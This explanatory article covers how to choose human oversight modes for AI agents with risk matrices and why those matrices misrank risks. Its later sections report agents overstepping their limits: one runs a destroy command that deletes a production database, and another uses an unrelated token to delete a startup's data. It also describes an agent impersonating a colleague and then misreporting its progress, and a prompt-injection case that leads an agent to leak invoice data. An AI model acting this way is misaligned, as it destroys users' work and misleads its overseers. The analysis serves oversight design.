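# Choosing between human-in, human-on and human-out-of-the-loop for the actions of AI agents

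## What are the three oversight modes, and how does a risk matrix choose between them?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a browser, a payment service or a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer). An ordinary chatbot answers a question about an unpaid invoice with a written reply, while an agent can open the invoice, look up the payment, correct the ledger and write to the supplier. Each use of a tool is an action, and the sequence of actions an agent takes on one task is an action chain. Whoever deploys an agent must decide how closely a person will oversee its actions. The three usual options, called oversight modes, are human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. Organisations often choose a mode by rating how likely and how serious the possible harm is, then looking up those ratings on a grid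 called a risk matrix.

Suppose a company tells an agent to reconcile the month's invoices and email the result to the finance director. The agent downloads the invoices, reads the bank records, matches payments to bills, corrects some ledger entries, writes a summary and sends it. With a human in the loop, an action goes ahead only after a person approves it, so the email stays in drafts until an accountant clicks "send". With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, so the accountant follows a live log and has a stop button. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the actions or watches them as they happen, although someone may review the log the next morning.

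When the accountant goes to lunch, an agent that needs approval waits to send the email, while an agent that is only being watched sends it. For that hour, the second agent is running with the human out of the loop, even if the company's policy calls the arrangement something else.

### Where the terms come from

Engineers studied how to divide work between people and machines long before AI agents existed. In the 1970s, one pressing case was work on the sea floor, which was dangerous for divers and too varied for full automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Much of their review concerned supervisory control, in which a computer carries out a task, such as unscrewing a nut, while an operator monitors it and takes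 back control if something goes wrong.

Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-level scale from human control to computer autonomy. It became very influential, but Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the influence was mostly bad. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control, but a surgical robot, one of Shneiderman's examples, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control than bare hands would. The same criticism applies to the three oversight modes because they lie on a similar scale.

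The "loop" terms were common in the debate on autonomous weapons by 2012 and appear in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on such weapons. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both without a command, but an operator can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The report quotes the US Air Force as expecting that people would "no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'". Five months later, Human Rights Watch (2013) matched these categories to the US Defense Department's terms, such as "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for human-on-the-loop weapons.

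Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but supervised it so little that it was in effect a human-out-of-the-loop weapon. C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, was one system that raised this concern. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, observed that its operators had half a second to override it and that few were willing to try.

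### Singapore's matrix

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) combined the three modes with a risk matrix in a voluntary guide for organisations that deploy AI at scale. PDPC released the first edition in January 2019 and the second in January 2020, both at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It had in mind systems that recommend products, approve insurance applications or suggest diagnoses. Singapore has since launched a separate framework for agents, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners reported in *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

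PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) defines the three modes in paragraph 3.14. With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends, and no decision takes effect without "affirmative actions by the human". PDPC's example is a doctor who consults an AI about an unfamiliar condition and then makes the diagnosis. (Approving an agent's action is slightly different, because the agent carries out the action itself once a person consents.) PDPC prefers the name human-over-the-loop for the middle mode, in which a person supervises and can take over when the model encounters something unexpected. Human-out-of-the-loop means that the AI has full control "without the option of human override", which goes further than having nobody monitoring it.

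That supervisory role was new in 2020. In the first edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), human-over-the-loop meant only that a person could adjust parameters while the algorithm ran. PDPC's example was a driver using a GPS navigator. The second edition kept that example, but it fits the new definition rather badly, because a driver who picks the route and holds the wheel is making the decisions and looks more like a human in the loop.

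The matrix in paragraph 3.15 plots the probability of harm against its severity, counting harm to an individual or organisation from a decision made about them. Each is rated low or high, which gives four cells. PDPC lets each sector decide how to define and rate harm, because a hospital will view a wrong diagnosis differently from how a clothing store views a wrong recommendation. Before rating the risks, the organisation should state its commercial objective and weigh it against them. Afterwards it should keep reviewing the risks and have a response plan in case its precautions fail.

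In the invoice agent's case, the company might worry that a supplier's confidential prices will reach the wrong inbox. It judges this serious but rare, which puts sending the email in the high-severity, low-probability cell. The accountant looks there for the oversight mode but finds only the words "High severity, Low probability".

The other three cells in PDPC's matrix also give only their position on the two axes, with no rating of how much the risk matters. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* explains that each cell in an ordinary risk matrix has such a rating, which may be a word such as "high", a score from 1 to 20, or a priority category.

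PDPC filled in part of the grid once, for an imaginary online shop that wants AI to recommend food products automatically. The harm is recommending a product the customer does not need. Severity is low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy, and PDPC says the probability "may be high or low". It concludes from the low severity alone that the shop can use human-out-of-the-loop, so the probability axis does not affect the answer. No other mode appears anywhere on the grid, and PDPC gives no worked example for severe harm. It calls the shop a simple illustration and invites organisations to try the method on harder cases.

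Suade Labs, which sells software that helps banks comply with financial regulation, chose human-in-the-loop because interpreting the results takes expert knowledge and a wrong suggestion could seriously harm a bank. It chose human-over-the-loop for tuning the software's model, because some customers prefer false alarms to misses and others prefer the reverse. Grab, a ride-hailing company, left the human out of the loop when allocating trips and kept the model's performance under review. It makes over 5,000 allocations a minute, so if a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, Grab would need more than 800 people working without a break. A poor allocation also seldom does serious harm.

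Severity matters in both cases, but so do expertise and volume, which are not on the matrix's axes. According to Computer Weekly, a third company, Singapore's DBS Bank, did consult the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose human-over-the-loop.

PDPC seems to have noticed the gap between the matrix and practice. In 2019 it told organisations to use the matrix to consider a decision's impact and to identify the level of human involvement "on that basis". In 2020 it dropped that phrase and warned, in paragraph 3.17, that probability and severity are not the only factors, though they are generally among the more important ones. A footnote lists others that may be relevant: the nature of the harm (physical or intangible), how reversible it is, the chance of recourse for the person harmed, and whether it is "operationally feasible or meaningful" to involve a human at all. PDPC gives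 the example of high-speed financial trading, where having a human in the loop is unfeasible.

The matrix doesn't handle that example well, because PDPC says elsewhere in the same chapter that algorithmic trading is probably riskier than product recommendations. The risk is a reason to involve a person, but the speed of trading makes that impossible, and PDPC gives no rule for deciding which consideration should take priority. It comes closest in paragraph 3.18, on safety-critical systems, where it says it would be "prudent" to let a person take control with enough information to decide meaningfully, or to make sure the system can shut down safely where human control is not possible.

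### Who filled in the cells

Some later summaries of the matrix put a mode in every corner, a simplification that PDPC itself began. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, a short summary of the second edition, replaces the grid with a single scale of "severity and probability of harm", with human-out-of-the-loop at the low end, human-over-the-loop in the middle and human-in-the-loop at the high end. The scale is easier to use, but it doesn't show where a severe but improbable harm belongs, such as the misdirected email.

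The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) reprinted the grid in its guide to AI governance and added three tiers of risk. Low-tier systems, where both the severity and the probability of harm are low, may run with minimal human intervention. High-tier systems, with high severity "and/or" high probability, need tight human control, and ASEAN recommends human-in-the-loop where both are high. Medium-tier systems need full or supervisory control, depending on the system and the industry. Taken literally, the "and/or" puts three of the grid's four cells in the high tier, and the fourth is low, so no cell is left for the medium tier.

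| Severity and probability of harm | PDPC, 2020 grid | ASEAN, tiers read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity, low probability | Human-out-of-the-loop (online shop) | Minimal human intervention |
| Low severity, high probability | Human-out-of-the-loop (online shop) | Tight human control |
| High severity, low probability | No mode | Tight human control |
| High severity, high probability | No mode | Human-in-the-loop |

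The two documents differ on the second row. An online shop that constantly recommends the wrong biscuits needs no supervision in Singapore's example but falls into ASEAN's high-risk tier. ASEAN is very unlikely to have intended this, since it also uses recommendation algorithms as its example of human-out-of-the-loop.

Commercial restatements have made the rule even stricter. In The Art of Service's *Singapore AI Governance Framework*, an online catalogue of compliance controls, human-out-of-the-loop is appropriate only when probability and severity are both low, a condition that PDPC did not apply to the shop in its own example. The operators' guide on the website Agent Liability attributes to the framework a recommendation to use human-in-the-loop when harm is both likely and severe. That advice is reasonable and agrees with the single scale in PDPC's summary, but it does not appear in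 the 2020 grid.

The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), prepared with Singapore's regulators, was published alongside the second edition. It asks whether the organisation has assessed the probability or severity of harm, but it bases its advice on choosing a mode mostly on practical matters. Human-in-the-loop suits decisions that human judgement would significantly improve, such as pricing million-dollar commodity bids. Human-out-of-the-loop suits systems that make thousands or millions of small decisions, such as forecasting an airline's need for spare parts. For human-over-the-loop, the Forum suggests that a member of staff review any result for which the model's statistical confidence falls below a set threshold. An organisation may also weigh its appetite for risk, its customers' experience and the cost of reviewers.

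### What the method takes for granted

The matrix rates one decision at a time, whether or not its cells contain oversight modes. PDPC defines harm as the result of "the decision" that an organisation makes about someone. This suits Grab, whose allocations are all of one kind, so one rating covers them all. The invoice agent's chain mixes reading, editing and sending, so the company must either rate each kind of action separately or give the whole task one rating. PDPC acknowledges that harm can build up across many decisions. Its example is a stock-picking algorithm that makes markets more volatile once enough investors follow it, but the matrix has no axis for cumulative harm.

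The method also assumes that someone can rate the harm beforehand. PDPC asks for regular reviews, so the rating may change over time, but the organisation still has to know roughly what the system will do and how much harm a mistake would cause. That is easy enough for a shop's recommendations. But an agent chooses many of its own steps as it works, so whoever fills in the matrix has to rate actions that nobody has listed yet.

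Human-in-the-loop is the safest mode only if the human really checks the AI's output. PDPC requires the AI to supply enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors behind a recommendation and their weights. ASEAN adds a warning about "rubber stamping risk", in which a person who has approved a long run of correct outputs gets used to clicking "approve" and misses the occasional wrong one.

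## Does a risk matrix rank even single decisions correctly?

A risk matrix can rank two harms in the wrong order even if the company knows exactly how likely and how costly each one is. Suppose the company with the invoice agent counts a probability as high above 10% a month and a loss as high above $10,000. There is an 11% chance that the agent will pay a duplicate invoice of $10,100, and a 9% chance that it will email a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, which would cost $1,000,000. The matrix puts the duplicate payment in the high-high cell and the leak in a lower one, because the leak's probability is below 10%. But the expected loss (probability times loss) is $1,111 for the duplicate payment and $90,000 for the leak.

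PDPC's grid doesn't assign modes to its cells for severe harm, so the company has to do so. It might choose human-in-the-loop where both ratings are high, human-out-of-the-loop where both are low, and human-on-the-loop in the two mixed cells. The table applies this rule to the two harms above and to two smaller ones.

| Possible harm in a month | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
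| Paying a duplicate invoice | 11% (high) | $10,100 (high) | $1,111 | Human-in-the-loop |
| Leaking a supplier's prices | 9% (low) | $1,000,000 (high) | $90,000 | Human-on-the-loop |
| Mislabelling a ledger entry | 30% (high) | $20 (low) | $6 | Human-on-the-loop |
| Missing an early-payment discount | 9% (low) | $9,000 (low) | $810 | Human-out-of-the-loop |

The accountant therefore approves every payment but only watches the emails go out. Someone also watches for ledger slips, which have an expected loss of $6, but nobody watches for missed discounts, which have an expected loss 135 times as large.

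### Why the grid gets the order wrong

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix correctly and unambiguously compares only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. On a two-by-two grid with hazards spread evenly over the cells, the fraction is one in eight, because the order is certain only when one hazard is in the high-high cell and the other is in the low-low cell. Other pairs share a cell or lie in cells whose expected losses overlap. For example, a 90% chance of losing $5,000,000 gets the same rating as the duplicate invoice.

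Cox then asked what conditions a matrix would have to meet to be consistent with expected loss. The conditions use three colours, with red for the highest priority, green for the lowest and yellow in between. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post from 2009, sets them out in plain terms:

- Every harm in a red cell must be a greater risk than every harm in a green cell ("weak consistency").
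- A small rise in both probability and severity must not take a harm straight from green to red ("betweenness").
- Harms of equal risk should have the same colour ("consistent colouring"). No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

These requirements rule out most designs. For instance, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose the two met at a probability of 50%, with severity on a scale from 0 to 1. A harm with probability 49% and severity 0.9 would be green with a risk of 0.44, while a harm with probability 51% and severity 0.6 would be red with a risk of only 0.31.

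Only one colouring works on a three-by-three grid. The top right cell is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow. Every harm in the lowest probability row is therefore green, however severe it is. If green meant human-out-of-the-loop, nobody would oversee the leak. Cox's proof assumes severity has a fixed maximum, which limits how bad an improbable harm can be, but a company's losses in dollars have no such limit.

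A two-by-two grid cannot satisfy betweenness, because its low-low and high-high cells touch at the center of the grid. Under the invoice company's rule, a harm with a 9.9% probability and a $9,900 loss gets no oversight, while one with a 10.1% probability and a $10,100 loss needs approval, even though its expected loss is only $40 higher.

The matrix does worst when probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that likelier harms tend to be milder. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example, a two-by-two grid on which probability always equals a constant minus severity. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with a cut-off at 0.5, and the constant is 0.75. A harm with probability 0.7 and severity 0.05 falls in a mixed cell, which counts as medium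 risk, but the product of the two is only 0.035. A harm with probability and severity both at 0.375 falls in the low-low cell, although its product is 0.14, four times as large.

The matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order. The products are at least 0.125 in the low-low cell and at most 0.125 in the mixed cells. Always dealing with the medium risks first would therefore be wrong every time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

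Cox also argued that the categories are a poor guide to spending money on prevention. The accountant's time is one such expense. A small risk might justify a ten-second check but not an hour-long one, and the matrix has no axis for how long a check takes.

The ratings are also partly a matter of opinion. Cox thought nobody could objectively assign a severity category to an uncertain consequence, and that two users might give the same risk opposite ratings. For example, a misdirected email usually does no harm but occasionally causes serious harm, so one assessor might rate the usual outcome and another the worst.

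*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, many of which come from treating labels as quantities. An ordinal scale, such as school grades, gives only an order. A company that scores a harm's probability as 3 and its severity as 2 may multiply them to get 6, but the 6 has no meaning, because the step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. The paper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One leaks an ounce five times an hour, and the other leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first would probably rate as medium and the second as high, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. So a matrix can underrate frequent small harms as well as rare large ones.

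Krisper would abandon matrices. Assessors would instead estimate a range for each probability and loss in real units, then simulate many possible outcomes. This shows the uncertainty, but someone still has to supply the estimates, and Krisper concedes that neither method works well when everyone has overlooked a factor.

### A test on blood transfusions

Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether Cox's bad case occurs in real data. They chose 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, because they expected the dangerous ones to be rare. They took frequencies from Canadian public health reports covering 1987 to 1996 and scored severity from 10 to 100,000 using criteria from Britain's National Health Service. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean that their rankings were exactly opposite.

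The matrix did better than Cox's theory might suggest. No infection in a lower category had a greater calculated risk than one in a higher category. Epstein-Barr virus, in the medium category, had a risk of 90, while risks in the low category ranged from 0.003 to 3, which is still a thousandfold range within one category. The researchers found a reversal only after generating four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these points fell in the medium category with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, below the low-category TT virus, which had a risk of 10 on the same curve.

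This is fairly weak evidence that the reversal occurs in practice, because it depends on infections that don't exist. But users of PDPC's grid have little reason to be reassured, because a grid with four cells is far cruder than the transfusion matrix, which had six levels of frequency and five of severity, with each step roughly ten times the last. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep using matrices, but only to "inform, but not drive" their decisions.

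The data also give a reason to doubt Cox's measure of risk, expected loss. Multiplying frequency by severity gives HIV a score of 0.1 and TT virus, which the researchers placed in the mildest severity category, a score of 3 on the observed data. Few patients would accept that TT virus is a 30 times greater risk than HIV. Someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes could reasonably reject expected loss. That doesn't justify the invoice company's matrix, though, because extra weight on severity would put the leak even further ahead of the duplicate payment.

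### How consistently do people rate risks?

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI models' replies to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists scored the severity and likelihood of potential harm, among other things, on five-point scales. Real differences between the replies accounted for only about 19% of the variation in the severity scores and 16% in the likelihood scores, and the rest came from disagreement and error. Researchers usually consider reliability poor when that share is under 40%.

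These figures may look so bad partly because the replies didn't differ much in how harmful they were. On average, a psychiatrist's score was only about half a point from the mean of the three. Still, they disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on ADHD, although agreement on suicide matters more for a safety assessment. Their severity and likelihood scores correlated at 0.914. Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists were relying on one overall impression of risk. If so, the second axis of a matrix would add very little.

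Raters can agree much better when they answer narrower questions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examined threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules that lets agents pay for things. Eight raters answered 21 specific questions about each threat, and a formula turned each rater's answers into a severity band. Two raters got the same band 92.3% of the time. After correcting for chance agreement, the score was 0.80 out of 1, with a wide margin of error (0.52 to 0.98). Raters who agree can still all be wrong, but the company's choice of assessor would matter less.

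Assessors who nearly agree may still place a harm in different cells of a small grid. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. PDPC's axes have only two levels each, so any disagreement moves the harm to a different cell. Reviewers also disagree about which of an agent's actions are risky.

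### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts all of Cox's criticisms but thinks they matter mainly when people use a matrix on its own. Talbot, who helped to build a risk assessment platform that includes matrices, values them because they are quick, show a lot of information at a glance and start discussions, which are sometimes more useful than the rating. And if a company is going to deal with its top ten risks anyway, their order hardly matters.

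Talbot thinks much of the trouble comes from vague definitions, and complains that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example. "Compromise of sensitive information" is too broad to rate, because it covers both espionage by a competitor and an email to the wrong person. Talbot wants assessors to state what might happen, what it would happen to, who or what would cause it and what the result would be. Talbot also agrees that a rating shouldn't determine spending. A leaking pipe in an office kitchen may be a low risk, but calling a plumber costs so little that the company might as well do it.

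These benefits are plausible, but there is little evidence that they lead to better decisions. A review summarised in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found no published study showing that matrices improve risk management.

The evidence on how well matrices communicate is better. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain. In the first, people who saw flood risks on a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 out of 18 comparison questions correctly. People who read a paragraph of text averaged 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

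Changing the labels helped much more. Each step on the scales stood for a fivefold increase, and in the second experiment some people saw the steps numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. They scored 10.39 on average, compared with 7.61 for the others. But colour may do some harm. Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre found that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most.

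Assessors can also record their uncertainty about severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked each of 272 experts to spread probability over five severity categories instead of picking one. An assessor rating the misdirected email could put 95% on the mildest category and 5% on the worst.

Public warnings are probably the closest parallel to oversight modes, because they also use the matrix to choose one of a few responses. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a framework that derives the warning level from probabilistic forecasts of severity and includes a way to evaluate the warnings. A company could evaluate its choices similarly by comparing the modes it chose with the harm its agents later caused.

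### Choosing among three modes

Some of Cox's criticisms matter less when the matrix only has to pick one of three modes. The company doesn't need to know which of two actions is riskier if a person has to approve both. If it had assigned human-in-the-loop to both cells for severe harm, ranking the leak below the duplicate payment would have made no difference. ASEAN's tiers, read literally, come close to this.

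Errors that change the mode still matter, and Talbot's defence doesn't cover them. Talbot wants people to use the matrix alongside other information when they decide, but a company that takes the mode directly from the matrix is using the matrix alone. PDPC's 2020 warning to consider other factors too is consistent with Talbot's view.

Agents are a particularly awkward case for a risk matrix because their likelier harms tend to be mild and their severe ones rare. The invoice agent mostly reads records and matches payments, where mistakes are common but do little harm. Few of agents' actions are irreversible, but one of those few might be a large payment to a fraudster. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management itself produces this pattern by making serious harms less frequent. This is probably true of agents too, since a company would soon stop using one that leaked prices every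 week.

That leaves many small errors and rare disasters, as in Cox's bad case. Whether the matrix reverses their order depends on the numbers, as it did with the infections. But both fall in the mixed cells, so the invoice company has the accountant watch for $6 ledger slips and $90,000 leaks in the same way.

A simple fix is to require approval for any action that could cost more than, say, $10,000, however unlikely that loss is. The accountant would then have to approve the email containing the supplier's prices. But the company would still need to recognise, before the agent sent the email, that it could cost that much.

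## What happens to probability and severity over a long chain of actions?

An agent that rarely does harm on any one action can still be quite likely to do harm over a whole task. If each action independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that n actions are all safe is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1% and the agent takes 500 actions, the chance of at least one harm is about 39%.

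The invoice company treats any probability above 10% as high, and such an agent's probability of having done harm would pass 10% at its 106th action. To keep that probability below 10% over a 500-action task, the company would need an agent that does harm no more than about once in 4,750 actions.

### Why the formula is only a rough guide

Actions in a chain are not really independent, partly because agents build on their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

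Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In most of them, the error that caused the failure occurred early, typically 18% of the way through, and became apparent much later. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. An AI model labelled the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct their errors.

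Agents correct their own errors fairly often. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in records of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically in two or three steps. On desktop tasks, the rate varied from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Correcting only some errors was no better than correcting none: agents completed 18% of those tasks when they corrected some errors and 21% when they corrected none, compared with 60% when they corrected all of them. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a lower rate of correction for a small model, Qwen3-8B, which recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps.

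A correction also has to come before the harm. An agent can clear text it typed into the wrong box, but it can't unsend an email. If the invoice agent caught half its harmful errors in time, the 39% would fall to 22%.

Dependence between actions can change the probability that a chain contains a harmful action, even if the average risk stays at 0.1% per action. If no chain ever contains more than one harmful action, half of all 500-action chains contain one. If every action is harmful in some chains and none is in the rest, only one chain in a thousand is affected. The expected number of harmful actions per chain is 0.5 in both cases. So if all harms are equally severe, dependence changes the probability on the matrix's axis but not the expected loss, which is the measure Cox used.

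Researchers also disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that this risk stays constant, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Ord abandoned this view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of success rates on tasks of different lengths found that the risk declined for every model.

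Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such data cannot settle the question. If some tasks are much harder than others, an agent fails most of the hard ones even at moderate lengths, so the long tasks it completes are mainly easy. The average risk then seems to fall with length, even if it is constant within every task. Zhao instead compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence of a decline. For five leading models, Zhao found some evidence against a decline, but it rests on assumptions that Zhao couldn't verify with the data.

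All of this concerns failing a task, and an agent that fails by giving up may not have harmed anyone. Still, the company has no good reason to watch the end of a chain less closely than the start.

### What should the company rate?

The rating also depends on what the company chooses to rate with the formula. The table applies the 10% threshold to the same agent four times, assuming a 0.1% risk per action, one 500-action task a month and 20 emails per task.

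| What the company rates | Actions | Chance of at least one harm | Probability rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.1% | Low |
| The email tool, over one task | 20 | 2% | Low |
| One task | 500 | 39% | High |
| A year's deployment | 6,000 | 99.8% | High |

Severity also depends on whether it is measured per action or per task. If the agent pays fifty duplicate invoices of $300 each, every payment is far below the company's $10,000 threshold, but the company loses $15,000 over the whole task.

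Even the number of actions depends partly on how they are counted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent, counts several shell commands joined together as one action. The same work could therefore count as 500 actions or as 50. Counting only the changes an agent makes to outside systems may be more informative. The agent that was waiting for Alex Turner took 98 actions but made only two such changes. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

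Published examples rate risk at different levels of detail. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) rates whole use cases in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), so an agent that executes financial transactions is rated as riskier than one that summarises internal meetings. Dayos, a software company whose experience IMDA describes, rates each type of IT request. This suits Dayos, and would suit Grab, because requests of the same type, such as password resets, are very similar.

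A rating for the whole task helps the company decide whether to use the agent at all. It is less useful for choosing an oversight mode, because a person approves individual actions. If the task were rated "high", the accountant would have to approve every file the agent opens as well as every payment. Rating each action separately avoids this, but only if the company can tell how severe an action is when the agent takes it.

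### When someone lacks a fact

The severity of an action often depends on something the agent or the approver doesn't know. In one case that Anthropic published, adapted from its internal log of agent misbehavior, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a piece of software). The agent listed the branches on a remote server, selected some by matching a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. But the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

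In another case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a cluster of computers. The agent looked through the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Deleting the job would do what the user wanted if it was theirs, but would destroy a colleague's work if it wasn't. The command has the same form either way, so a company that rates "deleting a job" in advance has to give both cases a single rating.

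A missing fact can be very expensive. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, recounts how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the database of an online course platform. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform, was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file". The events went as follows:

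1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform. The agent advised him to keep them separate.
2. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, the agent ran Terraform on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started to build it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
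3. Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile, he copied an archive from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it could not finish the job as it had been doing it, and would run "terraform destroy" instead. Terraform had created the duplicates, so it seemed logical to let Terraform remove them, and Grigorev let the command run.
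6. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted everything on the old list, including the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too.

AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored the database 24 hours later.

With the newer state file in place, the same command would have removed some unwanted duplicates. Grigorev says in Rootly's interview about the incident, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he teaches Terraform, so he had the skill to see the danger. He was also paying attention, since he had stopped the agent earlier that evening. But he didn't know which state file Terraform was using. He could have found out by reading Terraform's plan before letting it delete anything, and he now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

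In April 2026 another agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup. It had found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, said the company had created the token to manage web domains and had "no idea" it could also delete stored data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

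The severity of this deletion depended on how the agent requested it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same request directly to Railway's servers, the volume was deleted at once. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

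### When harmless steps combine

Sometimes an action is harmful because of how it relates to earlier ones, even though nobody is missing any facts about the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in one supplier's note, an attack known as prompt injection, lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor.

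The request looks fine because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the filename is unremarkable. An accountant who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, but approving it sends the auditor what the user wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if the proposed action and its details are enough to reveal it, as with a transfer to a prohibited recipient. They call it cumulative if detecting it requires relating the action to earlier events, or to the files and data the action depends on.

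To detect cumulative violations, they track the lineage of each file, meaning the data it came from. When an agent writes a new file z′ using inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the lineage of every input:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The symbol ⊇ means "contains at least". The rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps an input's lineage even if the agent copied nothing sensitive from it. The raw invoice rows therefore stay in the lineage of report.csv and of any later file the agent makes from it. Before the agent sends a file, a monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown".

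Lineage alone isn't enough to decide the auditor's case, because a proper file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor also has to check how the agent derived the file.

In a test with scripted variations on 16 attacks, the monitor flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without its accumulated record of earlier events, it flagged only 16. The exact rates may differ in real companies, but the large drop suggests that most of the detections depended on the record.

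A risk matrix has no such record. The company could reasonably rate "copy rows into a file" and "send a file to the auditor" separately as mild. Rating combinations instead is impractical, since a chain of 500 actions contains 124,750 pairs, before counting longer combinations. Grigorev's accident was similar, because replacing the state file did no damage until "terraform destroy" used it.

### When others rely on the result

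An action can also be easy to undo at first but hard to undo later. IMDA warns that changes may not be easy to reverse if they trigger further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. It also describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order too much or too little stock. Correcting the figure might take a few seconds, but it won't reverse an order that a supplier has already shipped.

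IMDA's example is hypothetical, and there is less evidence for this problem than for missing facts or cumulative violations. But the problem can arise in ordinary situations. IMDA gives scheduling a meeting as an example of an easily reversible action, because the agent can reschedule it. The action stops being easily reversible once somebody buys a plane ticket to attend.

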